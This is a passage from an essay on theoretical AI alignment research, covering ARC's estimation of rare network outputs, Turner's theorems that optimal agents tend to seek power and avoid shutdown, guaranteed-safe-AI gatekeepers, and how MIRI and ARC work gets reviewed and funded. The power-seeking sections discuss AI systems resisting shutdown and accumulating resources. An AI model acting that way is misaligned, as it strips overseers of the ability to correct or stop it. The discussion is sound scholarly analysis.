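In a layer of 256 neurons, a typical correlation might be 1/16. The first term is then 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003, so dropping everything after the first term loses about 2 per cent. Wider networks have weaker correlations, so the loss is smaller.

A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so *ρ* is 1. The first term then gives 0.25, but the true value is 0.341, and widening the network doesn't close this gap. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more accurate calculation for quantities that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

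With the corrections, cumulant propagation did much better than sampling on fairly shallow networks. With a width of 256 neurons and two hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as much arithmetic to match the accuracy of the best versions. With four hidden layers, it would need 10 to 100 times as much. With eight, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. In ARC's current code, operations that make up a small part of that count take most of the running time. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming would fix this.

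They also prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently demanding level of accuracy, their method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU and two other non-polynomial functions. They think they could extend the proof with more effort.

Even supporters of heuristic estimates try to prove theorems about them when they can. The theorem bounds the average squared error over all random choices of weights, but it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

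### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues tested how well the method handles rare events by replacing the final ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3.

They tested 205 random networks with four hidden layers, giving cumulant propagation about as much computation as sampling would need for 5,695 random inputs. A sample of that size usually misses an event with a probability below 1 in 5,695, and guessing zero gives a smaller typical error than sampling. At probabilities 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, the typical error from sampling would be ten times the probability itself, while cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 per cent. Cumulant propagation remained better than every method they compared it with until the probability approached 1 in 57 million.

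This is direct evidence that an estimate can be useful for events nobody has observed. But in this test, the researchers had a formula for the rare event, knew the exact distribution of inputs, and knew that the weights were random.

### Random weights and trained weights

The last of these conditions is the hardest to drop. If the average squared error over random networks is one in a million, then at most one random network in 100 can have a squared error above one in 10,000. But training doesn't pick networks at random. It searches for unusual weights that do well on a task, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it will find one of the networks on which the estimate is bad.

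Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not work well throughout training, but they used it to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network to reduce its estimated error. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the smaller network's weights stopped being random.

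The proposed remedy is to separate a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part. Cumulant propagation could then handle the random part, and ARC's planned record of training might supply the structured part.

In a compact proof, researchers similarly account for the structure they have found and then have to deal with a remainder. Gross and colleagues assume the worst about the remainder, while ARC presumes that it is random. Both methods therefore depend on how much of the structure people can find. If they miss some, a proof is likely to give a weak guarantee, but an estimate may be badly wrong without any sign of the error.

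Nobody has yet compared the two methods on a large trained network. The proofs cover trained networks but become less accurate as they get shorter, and the best estimates are for untrained networks. ARC has begun to study small trained networks too. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each, and one of the tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Of the three studied networks that ARC describes, its researchers fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

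## Whether a theorem's definitions match real AI systems

The proofs about networks that pick the largest number concern something anyone can measure. But claims about safety usually depend on words like "power", "harm" and "secret". A theorem needs mathematical substitutes for these words, so people can accept every line of a proof and still disagree about what it shows.

### The power-seeking theorems

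In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. A system with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of making people look happy would both do badly if somebody shut them down. Sceptics replied that this argument projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which they presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

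Turner and his co-authors model the world as a Markov decision process, a finite set of states with rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. The researchers ask what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

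Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a small example. An agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Each of the three outcomes lasts forever, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run.

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Candy is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, and waiting is the right choice in the other four. The proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the values of candy and chocolate turns any order that favours candy into one that favours waiting. Each order that favours candy therefore has a matching order that favours waiting, so the orders that favour candy can never outnumber those that favour waiting.

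The general theorem for far-sighted agents says roughly this:

> If one set of lasting outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first set as favour the second.

Some conditions apply to how the sets overlap. If shutdown is one of 100 lasting outcomes, and all 100 have different rewards, shutdown is best in only 1 per cent of the rearrangements of those rewards.

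Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

> power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions, of (the best total reward available from that state − the reward of the state itself).

Here γ is the discount rate, or how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a far-sighted agent has a power of 1/2 at candy, where it has no choices left, and 2/3 at the waiting state, where it can take the better of two outcomes.

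It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second move is twice as likely to be optimal. The theorems give conditions under which this can't happen.

The step from these results to human disempowerment is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues expected far-sighted optimal policies to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but said they did not yet formally understand when. They also cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, since trained systems are rarely optimal and designers don't choose reward functions at random.

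### What Turner later wrote

In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of his post. He still thought it was beautiful, but he called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do.

In the theorem, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas a reward in training is a signal that changes the network. Turner compares it to a setting for how strongly each example adjusts the weights. A network rewarded for finishing mazes might learn the goal of finishing mazes, the goal of moving towards the top right corner, or only a collection of habits that worked in the training mazes. Counting reward functions is little help in predicting which of these training will produce.

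A critic had already told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The best possible human for reproductive fitness would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner answered that physicists also start with simplified models, such as spherical cows, and add realistic details later. The critic replied that some simplified models describe a different phenomenon, and adding details doesn't fix them. Turner later wrote that the critic had been right and that his work was much less useful because he hadn't listened.

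Turner had by then removed some of the assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, his 2022 paper with Tadepalli, shows that the symmetry argument holds for agents that aren't optimal, as long as they are retargetable, which roughly means that changing some parameter, such as a goal, redirects them from one outcome to another.

The candy example shows why this is enough. Suppose a lazy agent considers only two of the three outcomes, chosen at random, and takes the better one. If candy is the best outcome, the agent gets it two thirds of the time. If candy is second best, the agent gets it one third of the time, and if candy is worst, the agent never gets it. The agent is therefore more likely to wait than to eat the candy in four of the six orders, as before.

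Turner thinks this version is more likely to apply to real training. But anyone using it still has to say what the parameter is in a real system, and why the settings that training produces should resemble a fair sample of the rearrangements.

### Counting outcomes

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics and asks whether it supports the argument that AI will disempower humanity. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Only the third would support the argument, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

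The formal definition of power makes this gap easy to miss. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. By that standard, a person who learns to read gains power even if nobody else loses any.

Thorstad's most interesting objection is about how the theorem counts outcomes. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, like counting a different sheep. In the earlier example, shutdown was one of 100 outcomes and was best in 1 per cent of the rearrangements. If 200 dream states replace it and the other 99 outcomes stay the same, the best outcome is in Dreamland in 67 per cent of the rearrangements. The theorem now implies that most reward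 functions favour a kind of shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two options. They can accept the conclusion, in which case engineers could apparently solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same and value them similarly. He has some sympathy for the second answer, but it means we can't learn much from counting states unless we also know what the agent cares about. The theorem was attractive because it seemed to work without that information.

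He adds that the rearrangements may be irrelevant to how a particular agent behaves. A system that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those values would make it avoid shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them instead.

This is a strong criticism of the counting argument, but a weaker one of Omohundro's original point, which didn't depend on counting. A system whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stay switched on, however many states we use to describe being off. The theorem showed that, under clear assumptions, this tendency can arise from the structure of the environment, without human-like instincts. But it can't establish how likely training is to produce a system with goals of that kind, which is what most of the present disagreement is about.

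### Guaranteed safe AI

The second case is a research programme whose supporters want guarantees about AI systems acting in the physical world. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods that they called guaranteed safe AI. These methods have three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification says which effects are acceptable.
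- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Even a flawless proof can be worthless if its world model is wrong. One critic argues that nobody has a good enough world model for the most important threats, or is likely to have one soon.

The critic compares the proposal with work that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021. They used formal methods to check part of the landing computer's design against every permitted input. The check could rule out certain design errors but not a defective transistor, and it didn't show whether the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to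 40 per cent.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing computer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that makes DNA with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The critic thinks that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what was possible. Simulating a human body for a year would mean simulating about 36 trillion cells for about 26,000 times as long.

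Omohundro, who helped write the 2024 proposal and an earlier paper with Max Tegmark, described the DNA example differently when he answered a similar criticism. He said they never meant for a computer to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. More generally, he wants to put a gatekeeper between a complicated AI system and the world. The system can reason in any way, but it has to supply a proof that its proposed action meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the gatekeeper blocks any action that comes without a valid one.

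This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body. Let *L* be the board's list. The theorem would then say:

> For every requested sequence *x*, the machine makes *x* only if *x* is in *L*.

Engineers could plausibly prove this about the machine's software, but the claim is much narrower than a proof that the machine can't cause harm. The board may make a mistake, someone may order several permitted fragments and join them into something dangerous, or someone may tamper with the machine. Omohundro acknowledges that protecting against physical attacks would require models of the device and the attacker that go beyond common practice.

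The method is also harder to use where nobody can write a list. A chatbot can produce a practically unlimited number of replies, and whether a reply misleads someone depends on who reads it and what they already believe. A gatekeeper would still face the original difficulty of specifying what "misleading" means.

The two sides also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. The critic mainly attacks the promise of certainty and would not object to formal models that give rough failure rates. Tegmark and Omohundro do promise certainty, claiming for example that a properly constrained system could provably never escape or invent a bioweapon. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for quantitative guarantees and a world model that represents uncertainty. This leaves room for a proved limit on a probability, though the limit would be only as reliable as the world model.

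Omohundro's strongest argument is that a complex system with no proof of safety is probably unsafe, because he expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every weakness in our software and hardware. If he is right, proofs about software are worth having even when they cover only part of the risk. The critic's examples don't contradict this, since the Mars engineers evidently thought their partial check was worth doing.

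In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the tools that the proposal needs. The critic, writing when interest in the idea was already growing, knew of no drone or DNA machine with a proof about its effects in the world. Even self-driving cars, where companies have invested heavily and lives are at stake, don't come with a proof that they won't crash, although their engineers verify individual components.

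### From leaked secrets to semantic security

Cryptographers once had a similar problem with the word "secret". In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives their early method as the precedent for his failure stories. He describes it as telling a story about how somebody learns something about your secret.

An obvious first definition of secure encryption, that an eavesdropper can't recover the message from its encrypted form, is too weak. Suppose a company sends its broker either "buy" or "sell", using a public-key system in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the broker can decrypt it. If the same message always produces the same encrypted text, an eavesdropper can learn which word was sent without decrypting anything, by encrypting both words and seeing which result matches.

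In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a better definition, semantic security. It requires that seeing the encrypted text gives an eavesdropper almost no help in efficiently working out anything about the message. An equivalent test is a game in which the attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and guesses which it was. The system passes if no efficient attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than 50 per cent of the time. The broker's system fails because the attacker is always right. To pass, a system has to add randomness, so that encrypting "buy" twice gives two different results.

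The new definition didn't prevent errors in later proofs. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have documented security proofs that were flawed or that established the wrong property. Both kinds of failure occurred with a method called OAEP.

Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP in 1994 as a way to scramble messages before encrypting them with systems like RSA. People came to believe that their proof covered a strong type of attacker, one who can see an encrypted message and then have others of their choice decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not cover this attacker, and that no proof of the usual kind could do so for every encryption function OAEP was meant to work with. Other cryptographers soon found a proof for RSA. By then OAEP was already part of an industry standard.

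The same year, James Manger described an attack on OAEP as the standard specified it. The repaired proof was valid, but in its definition, an attacker who submits an invalid message learns only that it was rejected. Real software could also reveal which of two checks the message had failed, through an error code or its response time. With a 1,024-bit key, about 1,100 carefully chosen requests were enough to recover a message.

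Kosoy, who takes cryptography as her model, can point out that the precise definition let Shoup find the gap and others repair it. The definition also set a higher standard than most people's intuitions would have. Koblitz and Menezes can answer that users had relied for years on a guarantee that wasn't there. Christiano can claim some support because Manger's attack is essentially a failure story about a system that had already been through the formal stage. He also notes that cryptographers still go back to informal stories when they need a new definition of security.

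He also admits that the precedent is imperfect. Most theoretical computer scientists leave the informal stage quickly and spend their time on precise definitions. They can also specify a hard case completely, such as a particular graph where an algorithm runs slowly, whereas a story about the world always leaves something out. Attackers keep breaking real cryptographic systems, and most of those failures are survivable, so cryptographers can learn from each one what the last definition missed. Alignment researchers may lack this advantage.

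### How to state the assumption

An author who proves a theorem about safety can reduce these misunderstandings by stating prominently which assumption the safety claim depends on. Turner and colleagues included a clear warning but put it at the end of the paper. One reader complained that the title still gives the impression that they had proved a central argument for AI risk.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful about this. It says power-seeking has been proven or measured only in certain settings, such as optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions and small simulated worlds called gridworlds. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable, and repeats Turner's warning about reasoning from optimal policies to trained ones.

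Describing a test that could count against the assumption also helps. For the counting argument, researchers could build a gridworld with an off switch and 99 other lasting outcomes, then train 100 agents on shuffled versions of one reward function. If the assumption holds for these agents, about one should accept shutdown. If 40 do, training doesn't turn reward functions into goals in the way the argument requires. A result close to one would be weaker evidence, since large language models learn very differently from small gridworld agents.

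Some checks don't need an experiment. Thorstad changed the description of shutdown but nothing a sensible agent would care about, and the count went from 1 to 67 per cent. Authors can test their own theorems this way before publishing, by splitting a state in two or merging several that look alike. If the conclusion changes, they should explain why their original description was the right one.

For a gatekeeper, the equivalent is to list everything people rely on but the proof doesn't cover, and then pay someone to attack each item. With the DNA machine, one team could look for dangerous combinations of permitted fragments while another tries to bypass the software by tampering with the hardware. Manger's attack is a reason to also check what the finished machine reveals when it refuses a request.

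## How each standard affects publication, credit and funding

Researchers can spend months challenging an assumption or looking for a better definition only if an employer or funder counts that as work. Universities and journals already know how to value a theorem. A referee can check a proof without an opinion about AI, so theorems are the easiest results to publish.

### Theorems in ordinary journals and conferences

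Andrew Critch worked on a bounded version of Löb's theorem at MIRI. He posted a preprint in 2016 and published the result in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Suppose the players are two programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than some limit, that the other will cooperate. The two programs will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both programs cooperate". If *S* has a proof, both programs can find it and will cooperate, which makes *S* true. The system can prove this implication,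 so it also proves *S*. A program that defects can't take advantage of them, because a sound system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length. Critch showed that a version of it still holds when programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as that limit is large enough. Logicians could judge that claim even if they didn't care why AI safety researchers wanted it.

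Alexander Appel and Kosoy took a similar approach in a 2025 paper on regret bounds at the Conference on Learning Theory. Their hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, as in infra-Bayesian theory, but the framework is one that learning theorists already used. The paper covers linear bandits and some small reinforcement learning problems, but does not address how much computation the learning would take.

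Conferences on AI also accept such work. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* describes a paper by Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. The problem concerns players who learn about each other by updating their beliefs over a list of possible strategies. This works only if the list includes the other player's actual strategy, which is usually more complicated than anything on the list. The three researchers presented their solution at UAI, an established conference on reasoning under uncertainty. Leike won the best student paper award there the same year, for a different theorem about learning.

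Acceptance shows that a paper's proof persuaded the referees and that its result interested people in the field, but not that its definitions match real AI systems. Turner's power-seeking theorems appeared at one of the most selective machine learning conferences, and he later called them practically irrelevant to alignment. The referees may still have been right to accept the paper, because they judged it as a contribution to the theory of decision processes.

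### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

It is much less clear who should review a result whose main value is supposed to be conceptual. The fullest outside assessment on record dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. MIRI supplied five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. The selection favoured work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

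Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about statements that a computer could settle in principle but not in the time available. The other concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves.

The funder recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei also took part as technical advisers. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. Daniel Dewey, a member of the funder's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. The fifth result, logical induction, was not yet written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

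Outside reviewers assessed novelty, technical quality, clarity and significance for "good reasoning under deductive limitations", but not whether the work would make AI safer. They also had to say how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, with suggested answers ranging from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work that only a few people in the field could do. The advisers judged whether MIRI was addressing a real obstacle to safe AI and whether the paper helped with it.

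Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the answers about how each standard affects publication, credit and funding. The clearest success was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about software that checks a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply prove that it should trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Kumar's method lets a program approve a successor with slightly weaker assumptions, which can approve one with still weaker assumptions, and so on for any chosen number of generations.

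The outside reviewer called Fallenstein and Kumar's work an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on any self-updating program, and the reviewer thought they still lacked a component such a program would need. One adviser found the work about as promising as other safety research. The other thought it was the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but less promising than typical safety research, because they expected AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than on proving theorems.

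"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and others, did worse. It describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects certain logical relations between them. One professor could see no reason why these particular properties were the right ones, and pointed out that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. If it grows like 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the algorithm needs about 10<sup>308</sup> steps when *n* is 10. An adviser added that a system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of falsehoods for as long as its computing time was limited, as it is for every real system.

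The third published paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about making predictions when the answers arrive later and later. If the answer to question *n* takes e<sup>*n*</sup> steps to arrive, a learner has seen only 13 answers by step one million. The paper gives an algorithm that eventually matches an ideal predictor, provided one is available to copy.

The paper's two outside reviewers were both unimpressed, but their reports are hard to reconcile. One thought a junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would then need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student would need "a day or two" for the main results. Only the first reviewer found specific gaps in the main proof. That reviewer also listed earlier papers on delayed feedback and said some already allowed unlimited delays,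 while the second knew of no other paper that did.

Even for a paper made of theorems, qualified reviewers disagreed about its originality and difficulty, though they agreed that it wasn't important. The funder, Open Philanthropy, found that reviewers considered the work overall technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Kosoy's unpublished draft on a related subject drew very mixed opinions. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

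The advisers also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That judgement looks better now than it might have in 2016, because today's leading systems are all neural networks.

### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews began, the funder asked Soares to predict them. He published his predictions and his answers to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016).

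| Paper | Chance Soares gave of a "good" outside review | How reviewers received it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking software | 10% | Outside reviewer favourable, advisers doubtful of its relevance |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Unimpressed, and found gaps in the proof |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | Very mixed |

He was right that most reviewers would be lukewarm, but he gave the paper they liked best only a 10 per cent chance. He had also said he would be surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. After the reviewer found the gaps, Taylor wrote clarifications and MIRI added them to the paper.

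MIRI had hoped for better from the solution to the game theory problem, which Soares gave a chance of more than 40 per cent, but it wasn't among the five results reviewed. Soares had counted "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result, and thought neither was compelling alone. One method takes account of logical relations, for example by giving mutually exclusive claims probabilities that add up to at most 1, and the other takes account of patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. Soares found it interesting that the simple ways of getting each property didn't work together. The attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

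The funder sent the two papers to different reviewers, so an outside reviewer of one had no particular reason to notice this.

Soares and the professors sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. One professor considered a doubly exponential running time a serious weakness. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods couldn't run on any computer at all, so an algorithm that needs an absurd amount of time was progress.

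In an email that Soares included, Yudkowsky went further and argued that a hard proof is often a bad sign. He thought people competing to look impressive are drawn to difficult proofs, and that when a solution looked hard, MIRI was still "flailing around". He expected that the ideas that eventually help would probably take three paragraphs to explain, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think anyone could have had them.

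If he is right, asking how long a graduate student would need penalizes the best work. Cantor's way of comparing infinite collections, for example, takes a few minutes to teach. But trivial results also look easy, so simplicity can't count in a result's favour. Better evidence of a result's value would be that good researchers had tried the question and failed, or that the answer lets them do something new.

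Some of the public argument that followed was about the comparison with a graduate student. One commenter said that if you told a bright student to work on AI safety, gave them no help and got these papers back, you ought to be delighted. The commenter suspected that the funder's comparison referred only to the technical difficulty of the theorems. Another pointed out that several reviewers had criticized the definitions, which meant those reviewers had considered the concepts too. The published reviews support the second commenter. Most of the five objections from the professor who disliked "Inductive Coherence" concerned whether the definition was useful.

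MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It remained more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction, and said that either its exposition was weak or the papers' importance was hard to judge from them alone. Soares traced much of the disagreement to two questions that referees could not have settled by reading the papers more carefully: how hard it is to align a powerful AI system without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and how far basic research can change what kind of system people build first.

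### What one favourable review was worth

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap. Its reasons for making the grant included uncertainty about its own assessment, the value of having unusual approaches in the field, and MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review. It planned to reassess MIRI more thoroughly in two years.

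The grant rose sooner than that. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate. One reason was that it had by then made more grants in the area, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. Another was that one machine learning researcher, who had an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field, had reviewed the work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited by MIRI's technical work.

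On balance, its advisers' views still left the funder sceptical, but it had become more confident of the weaker claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

One good review outweighed several poor ones, which can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer praises a valuable result of this kind 20 per cent of the time and a worthless one 5 per cent of the time. If you initially think the result has a 50 per cent chance of being valuable, an unfavourable review lowers that chance only to 46 per cent, while a favourable one raises it to 80 per cent.

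Researchers still can't ignore poor reviews altogether, because with the same figures, four independent unfavourable reviews would reduce the chance to about a third. The figures are invented, though, and nobody has measured how often reviewers praise conceptual work that later turns out to be useful. If they praise worthless work just as often, a good review is no evidence that the work is useful.

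### Failure stories and the comment section

Theoretical AI alignment is a small field, and the people able to judge a piece of work have often worked with its author. Christiano published *My research methodology* as a blog post and thanked three people for comments on a draft. One was Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation for the 2016 grant to MIRI. Christiano had been an adviser in that review, and his earlier collaboration with MIRI was one reason the funder avoided MIRI's older papers.

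Readers then argued with Christiano in public, and he rewrote a sentence after two of them found it confusing. Journal review would have taken months to reach that point. But nobody has to answer a comment, no editor makes a final decision, and a university hiring committee has no obvious way to give credit for a long discussion. LessWrong, the forum where much of this takes place, asks its users to review and vote on older posts once a year. This lets them reconsider earlier judgments, though the voters are again mostly members of the same community.

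In *My research methodology*, Christiano calls his reliance on plausible stories a "real, big divergence" from traditional theory and expects it to make recruiting theorists much harder.

He blames part of the difficulty on taste. He thinks computer scientists have become less willing to do work that is hard to formalize, though they have no principled reason to rush through the informal stage, and that academics usually choose problems they expect to solve. He also says that very few people use his approach, so alignment may not have spent unusually long in its informal phase. These are his own impressions, and he doesn't cite a theorist who considered joining and declined.

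Besides receiving prize money, a winner of ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge could show a future employer in alignment that ARC had been unable to defeat the proposal without a new idea. That is harder to explain to people outside the field than a theorem.

In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions if it ever had more money than it needed for staff and reserves. A prize works best when everyone can agree in advance what would win it, so it suits a conjecture much better than a problem that no one has yet stated clearly.

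### Problems that ARC can give away

ARC has found a way to involve academics even if they aren't interested in failure stories. In ARC's account of its current work, Winer says that the search for mechanistic estimators is easy to divide among specialists. One could extend the method for multilayer perceptrons to transformers, another could study Turing machines, and a third could work on a model from condensed matter physics, each using the techniques of their own field.

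A physicist who finds a faster way to estimate some property of a magnet can publish that as physics. Winer doesn't discuss credit or say that ARC chooses these problems because they lead to theorems. But a specialist would probably get full credit for solving one piece and little for showing that the pieces fit together into a method for aligning AI, which is the more important task for ARC. Jaffe and Quinn worried about theorists who claim too much credit and leave none for those who fill in the gaps. Here the difficult gap is showing that the pieces fit together, which most fields don't give credit for.

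The parts that ARC can't hand over to outsiders are also the least developed. Winer says that estimating a network's behaviour on real data still takes too much background to explain to them, although he thinks this will change. He calls the question of what an AI system should be aligned to the most neglected part of the agenda. Progress on it requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of alignment, and few people have both.

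Journal reviewers would also assess what each estimator does in its own setting, which would give ARC an independent check on the mathematics but not on its plan. The most detailed criticism of the plan so far has come from Matolcsi, in forum posts.

### MIRI's decision to keep results private

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would bring a specific safety benefit. MIRI thereby gave up much of the credit it might have received from outsiders.

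Nate Soares gave several reasons for MIRI's reluctance to share its research. He and his colleagues were in a hurry and wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed ideas. They also worried that a better understanding of intelligence might help people build dangerous systems sooner, and they couldn't tell in advance which discoveries would do so. Soares said a discovery might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by storing an upper and a lower bound for every number. This makes calculations more reliable but never faster, so a similar discovery would be safe to share. But it might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognize a cat by itself but was central to developing the programs that do.

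Some MIRI researchers noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought when they expected to publish. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave without a long approval process. These reports come from the people who chose the policy, and MIRI didn't publish any comparison of what they produced in the two settings.

Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less outside feedback, and give donors less to judge it by. It would also no longer speed up other people's research by sharing ideas as they arose. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and thought MIRI would experience most of them in full.

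He didn't think ordinary publication had served deconfusion well in any case. In a footnote, he complained that no AI venue accepts a paper saying that its authors are slightly less confused about something than they used to be. An idea usually sounds obvious once somebody has found the right way to state it. He apologized that his own academic papers explained poorly what he had been confused about. Much the same happened when "Inductive Coherence" was reviewed. The interesting part was a conflict between two papers, but each set of referees saw a modest theorem.

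MIRI kept its largest source of outside support after introducing the policy. About three months later, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $2,652,500 over two years, in addition to its 2017 grant. The money was for general support, including research, a summer fellowship and workshops for computer scientists. Other donors may have reacted differently, and the policy's overall effect on funding can't be determined without knowing how much MIRI would have raised under an open policy.

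Some drawbacks of keeping the project private became clearer after it failed and Soares couldn't tell why. Outsiders had seen too little of the work to help him find out, and they couldn't easily learn which approaches to avoid.

### Conferences and funds for theory

Researchers have since tried to create venues for unfinished theory. The ILIAD conferences, which began in Berkeley in 2024, bring together people from singular learning theory, agent foundations and other mathematical approaches to alignment. Participants can propose and run their own sessions, so somebody can present a definition they aren't sure about. That solves part of Soares's problem, because the audience already knows why the confusion matters. But university departments give little credit for a talk at a small meeting.

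The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with about £15 million, offers grants of up to £1 million and invites applications from established fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Its research agenda describes alignment problems in the terms those fields use, so a learning theorist can apply without first adopting the vocabulary of MIRI or ARC. The Institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-authored the debate theorem, which is a good model of the work such a programme can attract because it has a precise statement and a list of conditions that others can test.

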